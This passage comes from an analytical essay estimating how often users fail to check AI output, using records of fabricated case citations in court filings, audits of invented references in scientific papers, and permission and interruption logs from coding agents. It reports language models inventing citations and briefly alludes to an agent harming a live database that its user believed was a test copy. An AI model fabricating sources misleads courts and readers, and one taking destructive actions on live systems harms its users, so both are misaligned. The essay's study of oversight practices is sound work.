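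A more basic limitation of both studies is that they examined complaints, which open a lawsuit by setting out what happened and what the plaintiff wants. Most of the argument from earlier cases comes later, in briefs and motions, so most invented cases are likely to appear there. The brief in *Mata*, for example, opposed a motion to dismiss. Complaints also contain citations. Among those that people wrote freely, Cohen-Sasson found a median of 6.0 citations per 1,000 words in flagged complaints and 4.4 in unflagged ones, but he counted statutes and regulations along with cases.

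AI use may also differ between complaints and briefs. A plaintiff can fill in a court's complaint form unaided and then turn to a chatbot when the other side's lawyers move to dismiss, because answering a motion is much harder than describing a grievance. If many people do that, AI use is more common in briefs than in complaints. I don't know of a good reason to expect the opposite for pro se litigants, though lawyers might use AI more for either one.

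### A rate for federal pro se litigants

The two halves of the calculation match best for federal pro se litigants. Even for this group, the calculation needs five assumptions, two of which are little better than guesses.

The first concerns which entries to count. Langham's 308 pro se entries for 2025 include both state and federal courts. In the January copy of the database, 18 of the 25 most recent US pro se entries (72%) came from federal courts. Because that sample is small, the table below uses a middle value of 70% for the federal share, with a range of 50% to 85%.

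Second, each entry counts as one document with an AI fabrication. Some entries cover several documents and a few may involve no AI.

Third, the 41,490 pro se lawsuits that Shah and Levy report for fiscal year 2025 serve as an imperfect proxy for a year of federal pro se activity. The figure excludes prisoners' cases, which the database includes, and some of the 2025 rulings concern lawsuits that began earlier.

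Fourth, somewhere between 10% and 40% of these lawsuits involve AI-assisted documents. The lower figure is close to the estimates from both detector studies. Shah and Levy suspect that their estimate is too low if pro se litigants use AI more than attorneys do. Neither method can detect AI-assisted research when a person wrote the text. The 40% figure is a guess that allows for the AI use these studies miss.

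Fifth, an AI-assisted lawsuit contains two to six AI-assisted documents that argue a point of law, though this range is again a guess. Shah and Levy counted 23 docket entries in the first 180 days of the average pro se case in the second quarter of 2025, but these include the other side's filings and the court's orders and notices.

| | Lowest rate | Middle | Highest rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal share of 308 entries | 50% | 70% | 85% |
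| Federal pro se entries | 154 | 216 | 262 |
| AI-assisted share of 41,490 lawsuits | 40% | 20% | 10% |
| AI-assisted lawsuits | 16,596 | 8,298 | 4,149 |
| AI-assisted documents per lawsuit | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| AI-assisted documents | 99,576 | 33,192 | 8,298 |
| Recorded cases per 1,000 AI-assisted documents | 1.5 | 6.5 | 32 |

So courts issue rulings identifying fabricated material in roughly one in 150 AI-assisted filings by federal pro se litigants, with a plausible range of about one in 650 to one in 30. The ends of the range are fairly unlikely, because each requires every assumption to be off in the same direction. Most of the range's width comes from the two guesses, so better evidence on the federal share would hardly narrow it.

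A comparable rate for lawyers is harder to estimate. The same federal figures imply about 205,000 lawsuits with representation in fiscal year 2025. If about three quarters of the 208 lawyer entries came from federal courts, one such lawsuit in 1,300 led to an entry, compared with one in 192 pro se lawsuits before any adjustment for AI use. The sevenfold difference could reflect more AI use among pro se litigants, less checking, or both. Shah and Levy did not report flagged shares separately for the two groups. Surveys of lawyers are a poor substitute because they measure the share of lawyers who use AI, not the share of briefs prepared with it, and include those who use it only to summarise depositions or write emails.

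### One case in 41,000

Clio's *AI Hallucinations in Legal Filings* (2026) reports a far lower rate of one entry per 41,000 cases, or 0.002%. Clio, which sells AI software to lawyers, divided about 955 US entries in Charlotin's database by roughly 40 million US cases filed since January 2023. It describes fabricated citations as extraordinarily rare as a share of all filings.

Clio's division is correct, and Clio mentions the two main problems with it: the count includes only the errors somebody caught, and the denominator includes filings with no AI in them. But it doesn't show how much these problems matter. Under the middle assumptions above, one in 38 AI-assisted federal pro se *lawsuits* led to an entry, which is about a thousand times Clio's rate.

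Most of that gap comes from the choice of population, not from removing the non-AI filings. Dividing the 216 federal entries by all 41,490 pro se lawsuits, with or without AI, gives one in 192, about 200 times Clio's rate. Counting only AI-assisted lawsuits in the denominator raises the rate by just another factor of five. Clio's 40 million cases go back to 2023, when Shah and Levy's detector flagged one complaint in a hundred, and they include state courts, which handle over 90% of civil litigation. Many of those cases probably end without anyone writing a brief. A fabricated citation in a busy local court may also be less likely to lead to a written ruling that a researcher can find.

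The figure of one in 41,000 estimates the chance that a randomly chosen US court case has an entry in Charlotin's database. It doesn't measure how often people who draft with AI file something false.

### From recorded cases to unchecked filings

If we ignore errors that survive a check, the recorded rate equals *u* × *e* × *d*, where, as in the first section, *u* is the unchecked share, *e* is the error share and *d* is the detection share. An estimate of *e* would therefore narrow the possible values of *u* and *d*.

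Liu and colleagues gave the same 92 drafting prompts, modelled on filings that had got people into trouble, to eight generations of the model behind free ChatGPT. They looked up the more than 8,000 case citations in the responses and counted a citation as fabricated if it matched no real case or attached the wrong name to a real one. GPT-3.5 fabricated about 25% of its citations. The best release of GPT-4o, from mid-2024, fabricated 1.23%, but GPT-5.1, from late 2025 and the newest they tested, fabricated 6.57%.

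If a document has ten citations and each is fabricated independently, the chance of at least one fabrication is 1 − 0.9877¹⁰, or about 12%, at GPT-4o's rate and 1 − 0.9343¹⁰, or about 49%, at GPT-5.1's. (Fabrications probably cluster in awkward topics, which would lower both figures.) Take 30% as a round number in between. With a recorded rate of 6.5 per 1,000,

*u* × *d* = 0.0065 / 0.3 ≈ 0.022

Neither share can exceed 100%, so each must be at least 2.2%. If courts recorded every fabrication, about 2% of AI-assisted filings went unchecked. If they recorded one in ten, 22% did, and if they recorded one in forty-five, nearly all did. The minimum for *u* rises to about 11% with the highest recorded rate in the table, 32 per 1,000, and falls to 0.5% with the lowest.

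At least the filings that did go unchecked were probably cases of over-delegation. Suppose a lawyer who bills $300 an hour needs 20 minutes to look up ten citations, which costs $100, and catches 95% of fabrications. With *e* at 30%, the check is worth doing if a fabrication would cost more than about $350. If an opposing lawyer with the same rate spends two hours looking for a nonexistent case, that alone costs $600, not counting the judge's time or the harm to the client.

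The lawyer's own expected fine is much smaller. Vaquill found a monetary figure above $1 in 158 of the 587 US lawyer entries, or 27%, with a median of $3,000. If one fabrication in ten reaches the database, the expected fine per fabrication is about 0.1 × 0.27 × $3,000, or $81. Considering fines alone, a lawyer would do better to skip the check. Embarrassment must give most lawyers a good deal more to lose, but this is the same gap between a person's own stake and everyone's as in the law-firm example in the first section.

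Pro se litigants usually have no commercial legal database and may not know that chatbots invent cases, so checking citations is harder for them than for lawyers and seems less necessary. They can search for a case on CourtListener, a free archive of opinions, but failing to find it there is weaker evidence that it doesn't exist than failing to find it in a commercial database. Many also lack the legal skill to tell whether a real case supports their argument.

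### Who notices, and who writes it down

Everything above depends on *d*, and the evidence about it is mostly examples. In several, the people best placed to catch fabrications missed them.

In *Noland v. Land of the Free*, a 2025 California appeal, the court sanctioned one side about $10,000 for a brief with fabricated citations. It denied the other side's request for legal fees because it thought that side should have caught the errors, according to Clio. Judges miss fabricated citations too. In 2025 a trial judge issued an order that rested on fake cases, and an appeals court had to stop it, as Willison (2025) noted. AALRR's *A Plaintiff, a Defendant, and a Judge Walk Into an AI Trap* describes a 2026 dispute over shared custody of a dog, in which a lawyer cited an invented case called "Twigg". The title suggests that both parties and the judge were fooled.

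Other fabrications are hard to miss. The opening brief in *Perez-Castillo v. Blanche*, an immigration appeal in the Seventh Circuit, contained two dozen fabricated quotations and wrongly attributed seven cases to that court, which its judges were likely to notice. Illinois Lawyer Now's *Seventh Circuit Sanctions Attorney for Filing Brief with AI Hallucinations* (2026) credits the court with discovering the problems, which leaves open whether the government's lawyers had also missed them or had seen them and said nothing.

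A brief with many fabricated citations should be easier to catch than a brief with one. If a reader has a 10% chance of noticing each fabrication, a brief with one has a 10% chance of discovery and a brief with twelve has a 72% chance. The database would then over-represent the most careless filers, so it is a bit surprising that 28 of the 50 entries from January 2026 list just one fabricated case. Either courts do catch lone fabrications, or the judges in these cases mentioned only one example of several.

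*LNU v. Blanche* suggests that catching a lawyer once can also lead to the detection of problems in their other filings. According to Reason's *Ninth Circuit on AI Hallucinations*, the judges identified other cases in which the same two lawyers had filed briefs with similar problems, then ordered the lawyers to explain themselves. At least some of those briefs had apparently drawn no sanction before. If so, the chance that a fabrication gets recorded depends partly on whether its author has already been caught for something else.

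*d* depends both on someone noticing a fake and on a court mentioning it in a decision. Clio describes a lawyer who found fabricated citations in an opponent's brief and told him privately. The opponent threatened her with sanctions, then refiled the brief about a week later with the citations corrected and no explanation. The court apparently didn't know about the fabrication, and Charlotin's rule would exclude it even if he heard the story. A judge who spots a fake can also ignore the citation and decide the motion on other grounds. And many lawsuits end before anybody rules on a brief. Among the recent pro se cases that closed within 180 days and that Shah and Levy could classify, about 23% ended in a settlement.

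Opposing lawyers have more reason to check citations than they used to, which makes trends hard to interpret. EDRM's *Court Suggests That Opposing Counsel Also Failed to Check Citations* (2026) concludes from recent rulings that courts have not imposed a formal duty to check the other side's citations, but they increasingly hint that a prudent lawyer would. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* reports that lawyers have also learned to ask for the cost of contesting AI-tainted motions, and that an Illinois firm and one of its partners had to pay $59,500 to the firm that discovered their fake citations. Both developments should raise *d*, and with it the number of entries, even if lawyers' drafting habits don't change.

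### Solo practitioners and small firms

Pfefferkorn, in *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court*, examined the 114 US cases involving lawyers that Charlotin had listed by October 2025. She read the orders and looked up the size of each firm, sometimes guessing that a lawyer worked alone. Of the 129 firms and public offices involved, 50% were solo practices and 40% had 2 to 25 lawyers. The lawyers at fault represented the plaintiff in 56% of the cases and the defendant in 31%. Five lawyers appeared in more than one case, including one whom courts called out four times in 30 days.

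Small firms' 90% share of the cases does not by itself show that their lawyers are careless, because small firms also write a lot of the briefs, and Pfefferkorn did not have their share of all litigation for comparison. If, hypothetically, firms of up to 25 lawyers write 70% of AI-assisted briefs, each of their briefs is almost four times as likely to end up in the database as a brief from a larger firm (90/10 divided by 70/30 is 3.9). If they write 90%, briefs from both groups are equally likely to end up there.

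Any real difference could come from behaviour, resources or scrutiny. A solo practitioner with a full caseload has nobody else to check the citations and may have only a limited research subscription, as the lawyers in *Mata* complained. That makes checking harder, so some unchecked briefs from small firms may be a little closer to break-even than the same briefs would be elsewhere. Large firms have associates and librarians who can catch a fabrication before filing. Scrutiny may also differ. A small plaintiff's firm that sues a company will often face a large defence firm with the staff to look up every case the small firm cites, and the defence firm's own brief may be read less thoroughly. This would raise *d* for small firms and help explain the excess of plaintiffs' lawyers.

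I think scrutiny plausibly explains part of the fourfold difference, if there is one, but I doubt it explains all of it. The judge reads both sides' briefs, and fabrications by big firms do come out. Pfefferkorn's list includes K&L Gates and Morgan & Morgan, each with more than 1,000 lawyers, and Clio mentions a more recent incident at Sullivan & Cromwell.

### The plateau in 2026

In the spring of 2026, additions to the list seemed to level off at "around 350, 400 decisions a quarter", according to Charlotin in Scientific American's *AI keeps inventing fake cases. Lawyers keep citing them*. He said the list had appeared to grow exponentially as recently as the previous autumn.

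Successive copies of the database roughly agree. It held 912 cases in late January, 1,455 on 17 May and 2,184 on 10 October. That works out at about 430 additions per quarter in the first interval and 450 in the second. (Additions can run ahead of new decisions because Charlotin also adds older ones.)

If the number of entries stayed flat while AI use kept rising, the recorded rate per AI-assisted filing would fall. This could be because people check more or use tools that fabricate less, but it could also be because a smaller share of cases gets recorded. Charlotin told Bloomberg Government that keeping up the database was "really starting to feel a bit too much". Judges may also tire of writing about the problem. A fabricated citation that got three pages in 2023 might get a footnote or no mention in 2026, and the database does not include cases with only a passing reference.

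The earlier growth is just as ambiguous. US entries rose from an average of 131 per quarter in 2025 to about 290 per quarter in the first seven months of 2026, a factor of 2.2. Over the same period, the AI-flagged share of complaints rose from 10.5% to 18.0%, a factor of 1.7. Pro se filings were also growing, by about 30% between fiscal years 2024 and 2025. If that growth continued, the two factors together (1.7 × 1.3, or about 2.2) would account for the whole increase. The match is partly luck, because the detector flagged few complaints, but it means the doubling of entries is not evidence that people became more careless.

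### What an audit of random briefs would add

Checking every citation in a random sample of briefs would avoid the detection problem, but neither Charlotin nor any of the studies of filings described here did this. Shah and Levy hope to measure citation hallucination in future work, and Liu and colleagues inserted fabrications into appellate briefs from before 2022 to test software.

An audit would count fabrications whether or not a judge had noticed them. Dividing the number of recorded cases from the same courts and months by the audit's estimate of the total would give *d* directly. If 1% of briefs contained a fabrication, a sample of 2,000 briefs would turn up about 20, enough to put the true share between roughly 0.6% and 1.5%. At 20 citations per brief and one minute per citation, checking the sample would take about 670 hours. That is a few months' work for one person, or a few weeks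 for a small group of law students with database access.

Software could shorten the job, but people would still have to check each alarm by hand. The best system that Liu and colleagues tested, built on GPT-5, found 84.4% of the inserted errors. Its F1 score, which combines the share of errors found with the share of alarms that are correct, was only 55.0%, which implies that about 41% of its alarms were correct. Half of the doctored excerpts in the test contained inserted errors. Real briefs contain far fewer errors, so an even larger majority of alarms would be false. The same system also found several citation errors in old briefs to state supreme courts, written before language models were available. An audit would therefore need a comparison group from before 2022 to avoid attributing to AI the mistakes that lawyers were already making.

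## Audits of references in scientific papers

Researchers have checked millions of references in scientific papers, whether or not anyone had complained about them. Court filings still need this kind of audit. The detection share in such an audit depends on how well the researchers' method works, which other researchers can test.

References suit this kind of audit because a cited paper either exists or doesn't. Public databases list most real papers, and a computer can look up millions of titles. Language models also invent references often enough for an audit to detect them. Linardon, Jarman and colleagues (2025), in *Influence of Topic Familiarity and Prompt Specificity on Citation Fabrication*, asked GPT-4o for literature reviews on three mental disorders. It fabricated 35 of 176 citations (19.9%), with rates from 6% for major depressive disorder to 29% for body dysmorphic disorder.

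### Fabrications and failed searches

A reference that a program cannot find may still be real. The database may not list the paper, or the software that reads the PDF may garble its title. İlter (2026), in *The 17% Gap*, classed 939 of 5,514 citations in AI survey papers as untraceable. But 737 of these were real papers with garbled citation text, and only 48 had no discernible match anywhere. The paper now has the title *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?*

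Ready-made checking tools have the same problem. *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (Badalova and Mayr, 2026) tested five of them on 104 references, 33 of which were faulty. The tool with the fewest false alarms still flagged 20 of the 71 sound references and missed 15 of the faulty ones. At those rates, it would raise about 2,800 false alarms in a batch of 10,000 references with 30 fabrications, and catch about 16 of the fabrications.

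Some auditors check each suspicious reference individually, by hand or with further searches. Others estimate how many references are fabricated from the rise in failed searches since ChatGPT appeared, without trying to judge individual references.

### Subtracting the baseline

The largest audit, *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), takes the second approach. It examined 111 million references in 2.5 million papers from four archives. Three hold preprints, which authors post without waiting for peer review: arXiv (mostly physics, mathematics and computer science), bioRxiv (biology) and SSRN (social sciences, law and humanities). The fourth, PubMed Central, holds published biomedical articles, and the audit used a 10% sample of its recent papers.

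They first searched for each title in an index built from two large databases and matched 95.1% of the references. They then used a language model to remove references to websites and other non-academic sources, which left 2.33% unmatched. Extracting the titles again more carefully reduced that to 1.54%. Finally, they looked up the rest on Google Scholar and counted a reference as unmatched if they still couldn't verify it.

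The share of references with no database match was fairly stable from 2020 to late 2022. Zhao and colleagues treat that level as the normal rate of typos, garbled titles and database gaps, and attribute any excess to language models. For example, if 1.0% of references were unmatched in 2022 and 1.3% in 2025, they would estimate that 0.3% of references in 2025 were fabricated, but they could not identify which ones.

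| Archive | Excess unmatched references, August 2025 | Estimated number that month |
|---|---|---|
| PubMed Central | 0.27% | 8,140 |
| arXiv | 0.39% | 3,353 |
| SSRN | 1.91% | 767 |
| bioRxiv | 0.21% | 478 |

The data end in August 2025. Zhao and colleagues estimated 146,932 fabricated references for the year by assuming that the trends continued to December. Nearly two thirds of the August total comes from PubMed Central, where they apparently scaled up the result from the 10% sample.

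The subtraction works only if the rate of ordinary failures would have stayed the same without language models. If authors started citing more sources that the databases miss, the subtraction would count the extra references as fabrications. In PubMed Central, an increase of a tenth of a percentage point in that rate would account for more than a third of the estimate.

There is decent evidence that language models caused much of the rise. The excess is larger in arXiv subfields whose abstracts show more signs of AI-assisted writing (a correlation of 0.44), and the same pattern holds between individual papers. The rise was steepest from mid-2024, well after researchers began using AI for writing in early 2023. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the delay reflects the arrival of AI tools that search the literature and produce citations. If so, the excess would reflect people delegating the search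 for references, the use that most needs checking.

### Audits that verify individual references

In *Fabricated citations*, Topaz, Roguin and Gupta (2026) audited 2.5 million open-access papers in PubMed Central from January 2023 to mid-February 2026. They kept the 97.1 million references that carried a PubMed identifier (a number that PubMed gives each paper it lists) and compared each reference with the record for that number. They used a language model to remove harmless mismatches, such as abbreviated titles, then searched four databases for the remaining titles. They classed a reference as fabricated if none of the databases listed it.

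This left 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 papers. In 2023, one paper in 2,828 had at least one fabricated reference. The rate rose to one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026. Three reviewers examined a sample of 500 entries, and Topaz and colleagues used their reviews to estimate that 91% of the system's detections are correct. They did not estimate how many fabrications it misses.

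In *HalluCitation Matters*, Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026) checked 17,842 papers from ACL, NAACL and EMNLP, three leading conferences on language technology. They used software to narrow about 740,000 citations to 4,104 candidates, then checked those by hand, moving to the next paper once they found one fabrication. They found fabricated citations in 20 papers from 2024 and 275 from 2025. They considered only citations that mentioned arXiv or conferences in this field, so they would have missed an invented article in a medical journal.

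In *GHOSTCITE*, Xu, Qiu and colleagues (2026) examined 56,381 papers published between 2020 and 2025 at eight conferences on AI and computer security. Their software flagged 2,530 citations, which sixteen research assistants spent about a month checking. More than half were valid, 490 pointed to websites and other non-academic sources, and 739 were invalid, of which 603 were untraceable and 136 had serious errors in their details.

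The smallest audit, and the easiest to inspect, is *Testing Our Foundations* by Denny, Barbre and colleagues (2027), a paper for a February 2027 conference. They started with 113,588 references in publications on computing education since 2021, narrowed these to 464 candidates, and searched for each by hand. They found 30 fabricated references in 14 papers, all from 2025 or 2026. One credits a nonexistent study of novice programmers to Denny's co-author Andrew Luxton-Reilly, listed as "Andrew et al. Luxton-Reilly".

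| Audit | Field | Earlier share of papers | Latest share of papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topaz and colleagues | Biomedicine | 0.04% (2023) | 0.36% (early 2026) |
| Sakai and colleagues | Language technology | 0.28% (2024) | 2.59% (2025) |
| Xu and colleagues | AI and computer security | 0.89% (2020–2024 average) | 1.61% (2025) |
| Denny and colleagues | Computing education, largest venue | 3 references (2025) | 2.3%, or 17 references (2026) |

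### Why the rates differ

Topaz and Zhao audited largely the same biomedical archive but found very different rates of fabricated references. Topaz and colleagues report 51.3 fabrications per 10,000 papers for the last quarter of 2025. They are apparently counting fabricated references rather than papers that contain them, since for the same weeks of early 2026 they report both 56.9 fabrications per 10,000 papers and one affected paper in 277, which is 36 per 10,000. They checked about 39 references per paper, so roughly 0.013% of references were fabricated in the last quarter of 2025. Zhao and colleagues estimate 0.27% for August, about twenty times as high.

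The identifier rule probably explains most of this gap. A paper that doesn't exist has no PubMed identifier, so Topaz could catch an invented reference only if it carried a wrong one. Linardon found that 21 of the 33 DOIs (another kind of identifier) that GPT-4o supplied for fabricated citations led to unrelated real articles. But invented references with no PubMed identifier would fall among the 23% that Topaz excluded. Drift in Zhao's baseline could explain some of the rest.

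The conference audits may also miss many fabricated citations. Xu and colleagues checked 400 citations that their software had accepted and found no invalid ones. But if 0.39% of the accepted citations were fabricated (the rate Zhao estimated for arXiv), a sample of 400 would contain no fabricated ones about one time in five.

The number of fabricated references an audit finds also depends on how it defines them. Zhao and Xu match only titles, so they miss references that pair a real title with invented authors. Of the 30 fabricated references that Denny found, 17 were of this kind, so an audit of titles alone would have found only 13. Sakai counted a reference to a recognisable paper as fabricated if at least two key details were wrong.

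People also produced bad references before they had chatbots. In Xu's data, 0.76% to 0.98% of papers each year from 2020 to 2024 had an invalid citation. Subtracting the average of 0.89% from the 2025 figure leaves 0.72%, so more than half of the affected papers in 2025 are about what we would expect from earlier years. Sixteen papers cite a well-known study called AugMix under the same wrong title, which Xu and colleagues traced to the "cite" button on OpenReview, a site that hosts conference submissions. The researchers who copied that title didn't check it either, but they were relying on the button rather than on AI. Such copying is unlikely to explain the ninefold rise Sakai found in a single year.

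Fields differ in how much their authors use AI and in who those authors are. Zhao found the highest rates of nonexistent references in the social sciences and computer science, where AI-assisted writing is common. Small teams and authors with few earlier publications were also more likely to cite them. Newcomers have more trouble spotting an implausible title, so *k* is lower for the same glance at a reference list.

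As with commands and sessions, the rate depends on the unit, here references or papers. If papers have 40 references each and 0.3% of all references are fabricated, 12% of papers are affected when each has one fabrication, but only 1.2% when each has ten. Topaz found an average of 1.4 fabricated references per affected paper. On arXiv, the share of papers with a few unmatched references (up to 10% of the list) rose by 3.6 percentage points, while the share with at least half unmatched rose by 0.1 points. This looks more like many authors letting a few AI suggestions through than a few authors leaving all their references to AI.

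### What researchers say about checking references

Xu and colleagues also surveyed researchers, recruiting them on social media and by emailing 300 authors and committee members from the same eight conferences. They got 94 usable responses. Of the 75 people who use AI tools for research, 65 said they always look up an AI-supplied reference, even if it looks perfect. Fifty of the 75 ask chatbots to find references, and 47 of those had come across invented papers, so they must have checked at least some of the suggestions.

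In the same survey, 39 of the 94 respondents said they had at some point pasted a reference entry from the internet without checking it. Xu and colleagues contrast this with the high rate of reported checking and suspect that respondents exaggerated their diligence. They may be right, but the two answers are compatible, because the pasting question covered anyone who had *ever* done it, 26 of the 39 said they do it rarely, and most such entries come from sources other than chatbots.

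Peer review catches few fabricated references. Only 7 of the 30 reviewers in the survey said they check reference lists carefully. Zhao checked the published versions of 2,241 bioRxiv preprints that had unmatched references and estimated that 85.3% of the fabrications were still there. Audits of published papers therefore give a fairly good picture of what authors submitted, at least for papers that journals accept.

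### The rate among AI-assisted papers

The shares in the table above include papers written without AI. Xu's audit and survey cover roughly the same group of researchers, so they can be combined to estimate a rate for AI-assisted papers. In the survey, 75 of the 86 people who answered the question (87%) use AI tools, and 50 of the 86 (58%) use chatbots to find references. The second group is the relevant one, because someone who only asks a chatbot to fix grammar is unlikely to end up with an invented citation.

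The table divides the excess of 0.72% for 2025 by several possible shares of AI-assisted papers.

| Assumed share of papers with AI-suggested references | Share of those papers with an excess invalid citation | Or one in |
|---|---|---|
| 87% | 0.8% | 121 |
| 58% | 1.2% | 81 |
| 30% | 2.4% | 42 |
| 10% | 7.2% | 14 |

The 58% is a share of people, and the share of papers could be higher or lower. Someone who uses a chatbot to find references may do so for only one paper in five, but a paper with five authors has AI-suggested references if any one of them used a chatbot to find some. Estimates based on the text, like those Zhao made from arXiv abstracts, count papers directly. But they miss people who use AI only for research, as do the detector studies of court complaints.

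Applying the same four shares to Topaz's one paper in 277 would give a rate between 0.4% and 3.6% for biomedicine. Computer scientists may well use AI more than doctors do, which would make the upper half of that range more likely.

As with court filings, the share of papers with unchecked references can be estimated from the share with fabricated ones. Suppose an author takes five references from a chatbot and checks none, and each has a 20% chance of being fabricated, close to the rate Linardon found. The chance of at least one fabrication is then 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%. If 1.2% of papers with AI-suggested references contain a fabrication, then about 2% of papers with AI-suggested references went unchecked (0.012 / 0.67).

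The estimated share of unchecked papers is higher if the AI tool is more reliable, because each fabrication found then represents more unchecked papers. Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, found that 3% to 13% of the web links cited by ten AI systems had probably never existed. If each reference has a 3% chance of being fabricated, a paper with five unchecked references has a 14% chance of including at least one fabrication, and the estimated share of unchecked papers is about 9%.

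Both figures are calculated as if the audit caught every fabrication. If it caught only one in ten, which is plausible given the gap between Topaz and Zhao, the figures become roughly 20% and 90%. So these data are consistent with most authors checking what a chatbot suggests, but they don't establish that most do.

Papers whose references did go unchecked were probably cases of over-delegation. Looking up five titles takes about five minutes. If 20% of references are fabricated, that finds one fake on average. If 3% are, finding one takes about 33 minutes. A single fake can waste that much of its readers' time, and the consequences for the author can be much worse. Badalova and Mayr note that the organisers of ACL 2026 found citations to nonexistent papers in more than 100 accepted papers during final checks, and Denny and colleagues report that some venues now reject papers with fabricated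 references without reviewing them.

### Unchecked work that an audit can't detect

A real reference looks the same whether or not the author checked it. If a chatbot fabricates 20% of its references, 80% of the unchecked ones are real, and if it fabricates 3%, 97% are. A better chatbot could therefore reduce the number of fabrications even if authors checked less. Automatic checking could do the same. When Rao and colleagues gave three models a tool for testing links, the share of broken links in the models' answers fell below 1%. Authors who use such a tool may not check references themselves, but they also have little reason to.

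Zhao found a possible trace of these invisible cases. Fabricated references tend to credit authors who are already prolific and widely cited. The real references in the same papers also credit such authors more than references in similar papers without fabrications do. This suggests that AI picked some of the real references too, but it doesn't show whether anyone read them before citing them.

A real paper may also fail to support the sentence that cites it. Zhao and colleagues consider this more common than fabrication and much harder to detect, since somebody has to read both papers. In Xu's survey, 13 of the 75 AI users had cited an AI-suggested paper without reading its full text. Reading the abstract is enough for some citations, so not all of these were over-delegation.

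No database lists the correct versions of the parts of a paper besides its references, such as summaries of earlier findings, statistical code and descriptions of methods. Zhao and colleagues argue that AI errors are probably more common in government reports, clinical notes and journalism, which lack science's indexes and editorial review. But their data include no such documents, and checking habits may differ between kinds of work, since an author who pastes in references without reading them might still check every line of a dosage table.

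## Usage records from coding agents

Many coding agents ask the user for permission before they act and log the answer, which gives a more direct record of checking than an audit of references does. The company that runs the agent can therefore count opportunities to check even when nothing went wrong. An audit of references can't show whether an author looked up a reference that turned out to be real.

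Most of the published figures concern Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic. It reads and edits files and runs shell commands, which are typed instructions that can do almost anything on a computer. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) describes the original default, under which the agent asked for approval before every file change and shell command. Users could also tell it to stop asking about a type of command, or start it in bypass mode, which turns off all prompts.

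### What the logs leave out

The logs record which mode a session ran in, what the agent asked to do, how the user answered, how long the agent worked and whether the user interrupted it. Researchers usually count in *turns*. A turn begins when the user sends an instruction and ends when the agent finishes or asks a question, or when the user interrupts it.

Approvals in the log don't reliably show whether a user checked an agent's work. A user may approve a command without reading it, or may check the work without leaving an approval in the log, by watching the agent on screen, running tests in another program or reading every changed line the next morning. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) found in *Let the Agent Do It?* that developers oversee agents before, during and after a run.

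The logs also don't reliably show what the agent could have damaged. Some developers run agents in a container, a sealed-off environment that they can delete and rebuild in minutes. Others run them on a laptop that holds the passwords to a live database. Suppose reading a prompt takes five seconds of a developer's time at $100 an hour, or about 14 cents. If one command in 1,000 is harmful and reading catches 60% of the harmful ones, reading is worthwhile when a harmful command would cost more than about $230. Approving without reading is then reasonable in most containers and over-delegation on most live systems, but the log entry is the same. (Users can also be wrong about this. Lemkin thought his test version had its own database.)

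### Auto-approval and interruptions

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers interactive use of Claude Code by people who signed up after 19 September 2025. Users with fewer than 50 sessions used full auto-approve in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Interruptions also rose, from about 5% of turns among users with around ten sessions to about 9% among experienced users.

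Anthropic interprets the two trends as a change in how users supervise the agent. New users approve each step and have little reason to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. If this is right, the rise in auto-approval doesn't mean that users have become more negligent.

The interpretation is plausible, but the figures don't establish it. Someone who joined after 19 September needed about five sessions a day to reach 750 by the time the study came out in February. The high end of the trend therefore comes from extremely heavy users, who may have preferred auto-approve from the start. The two trends may also come from different sessions. If 40% of experienced users' sessions run on auto-approve and nobody interrupts those, the interruptions could all come from the other 60%. An interruption rate for auto-approve sessions alone would settle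 this, but Anthropic didn't publish one.

Even at the higher rate, most sessions probably contain no interruption. A typical session has about four turns, according to Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026). If interruptions are independent, the chance of at least one in a session is 19% for new users (1 − 0.95⁴) and 31% for experienced ones (1 − 0.91⁴). Both figures would be lower if interruptions cluster in certain sessions. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* summarised the February result as showing that experienced users grant more freedom but don't intervene much more often.

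Many interruptions also have little to do with catching errors. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, users supplied missing technical context or corrections in 32%, and found the agent slow, stuck or excessive in 17%. In others, users had enough help already or wanted to do the next step themselves. If the 32% holds for experienced users, they stop the agent to correct it or give it context in about 3% of turns.

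Other records suggest that people delegate more where it works better. Among Anthropic's own staff, the agent's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. In the June study of about 400,000 sessions, each instruction from a novice set off about five actions by the agent, compared with 12 for an expert. Novices reached verified success, which requires evidence such as passing tests, in 15% of sessions, compared with 28% to 33% for users rated intermediate or higher. Longer chains of unsupervised work therefore went with better results, but a language model rated both expertise and success from the transcripts. It judged expertise partly by what users asked the agent to verify, so people who checked more were more likely to count as experts.

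Anthropic also sells access to its models to companies that build their own agents, and the data from this use is broader but less detailed. In a sample of 998,481 actions by such agents, 73% appeared to have a person involved in some way and 0.8% appeared irreversible. Human involvement was lower for complex tasks (67%) than for the simplest ones (87%). Anthropic treats the involvement figures as upper bounds because its classifier sometimes detected a person where there was none. However, the classifier had no access to human review outside the recorded exchange, which would make true involvement higher.

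### How long agents run

The median turn in Claude Code lasted about 45 seconds. The February study focused on the longest 0.1% of turns, which grew from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026, then shortened somewhat. The increase was smooth, with no jumps when new models came out. Anthropic concluded that more capable models were only part of the cause and that there was a "deployment overhang", meaning models could handle more autonomy than users gave them.

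That would be evidence of under-delegation. Anthropic supports the claim with an estimate by METR, an organisation that tests AI capabilities, that the model Claude Opus 4.5 could complete tasks that take a person nearly five hours. But, as Anthropic notes, that is the time a person needs, and the agent may be much faster. An agent that finishes five hours of human work in 42 minutes is already working at that limit. METR also estimates that the model fails half the time on tasks of this length, which makes *p* 0.5 and almost any competent check worth making. And most short turns presumably end because the task was small, not because the user distrusts the agent.

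Jellyfish Research's *AI Agent Autonomy* provides figures from outside Anthropic, although they concern the same product. The data come from customers of Jellyfish, which sells software for tracking the work of engineering teams. The median session lasted one minute, and one in a thousand lasted at least 94 minutes. These times include idle periods. One agent ran for over three hours because it was waiting for an automated build and test process to finish.

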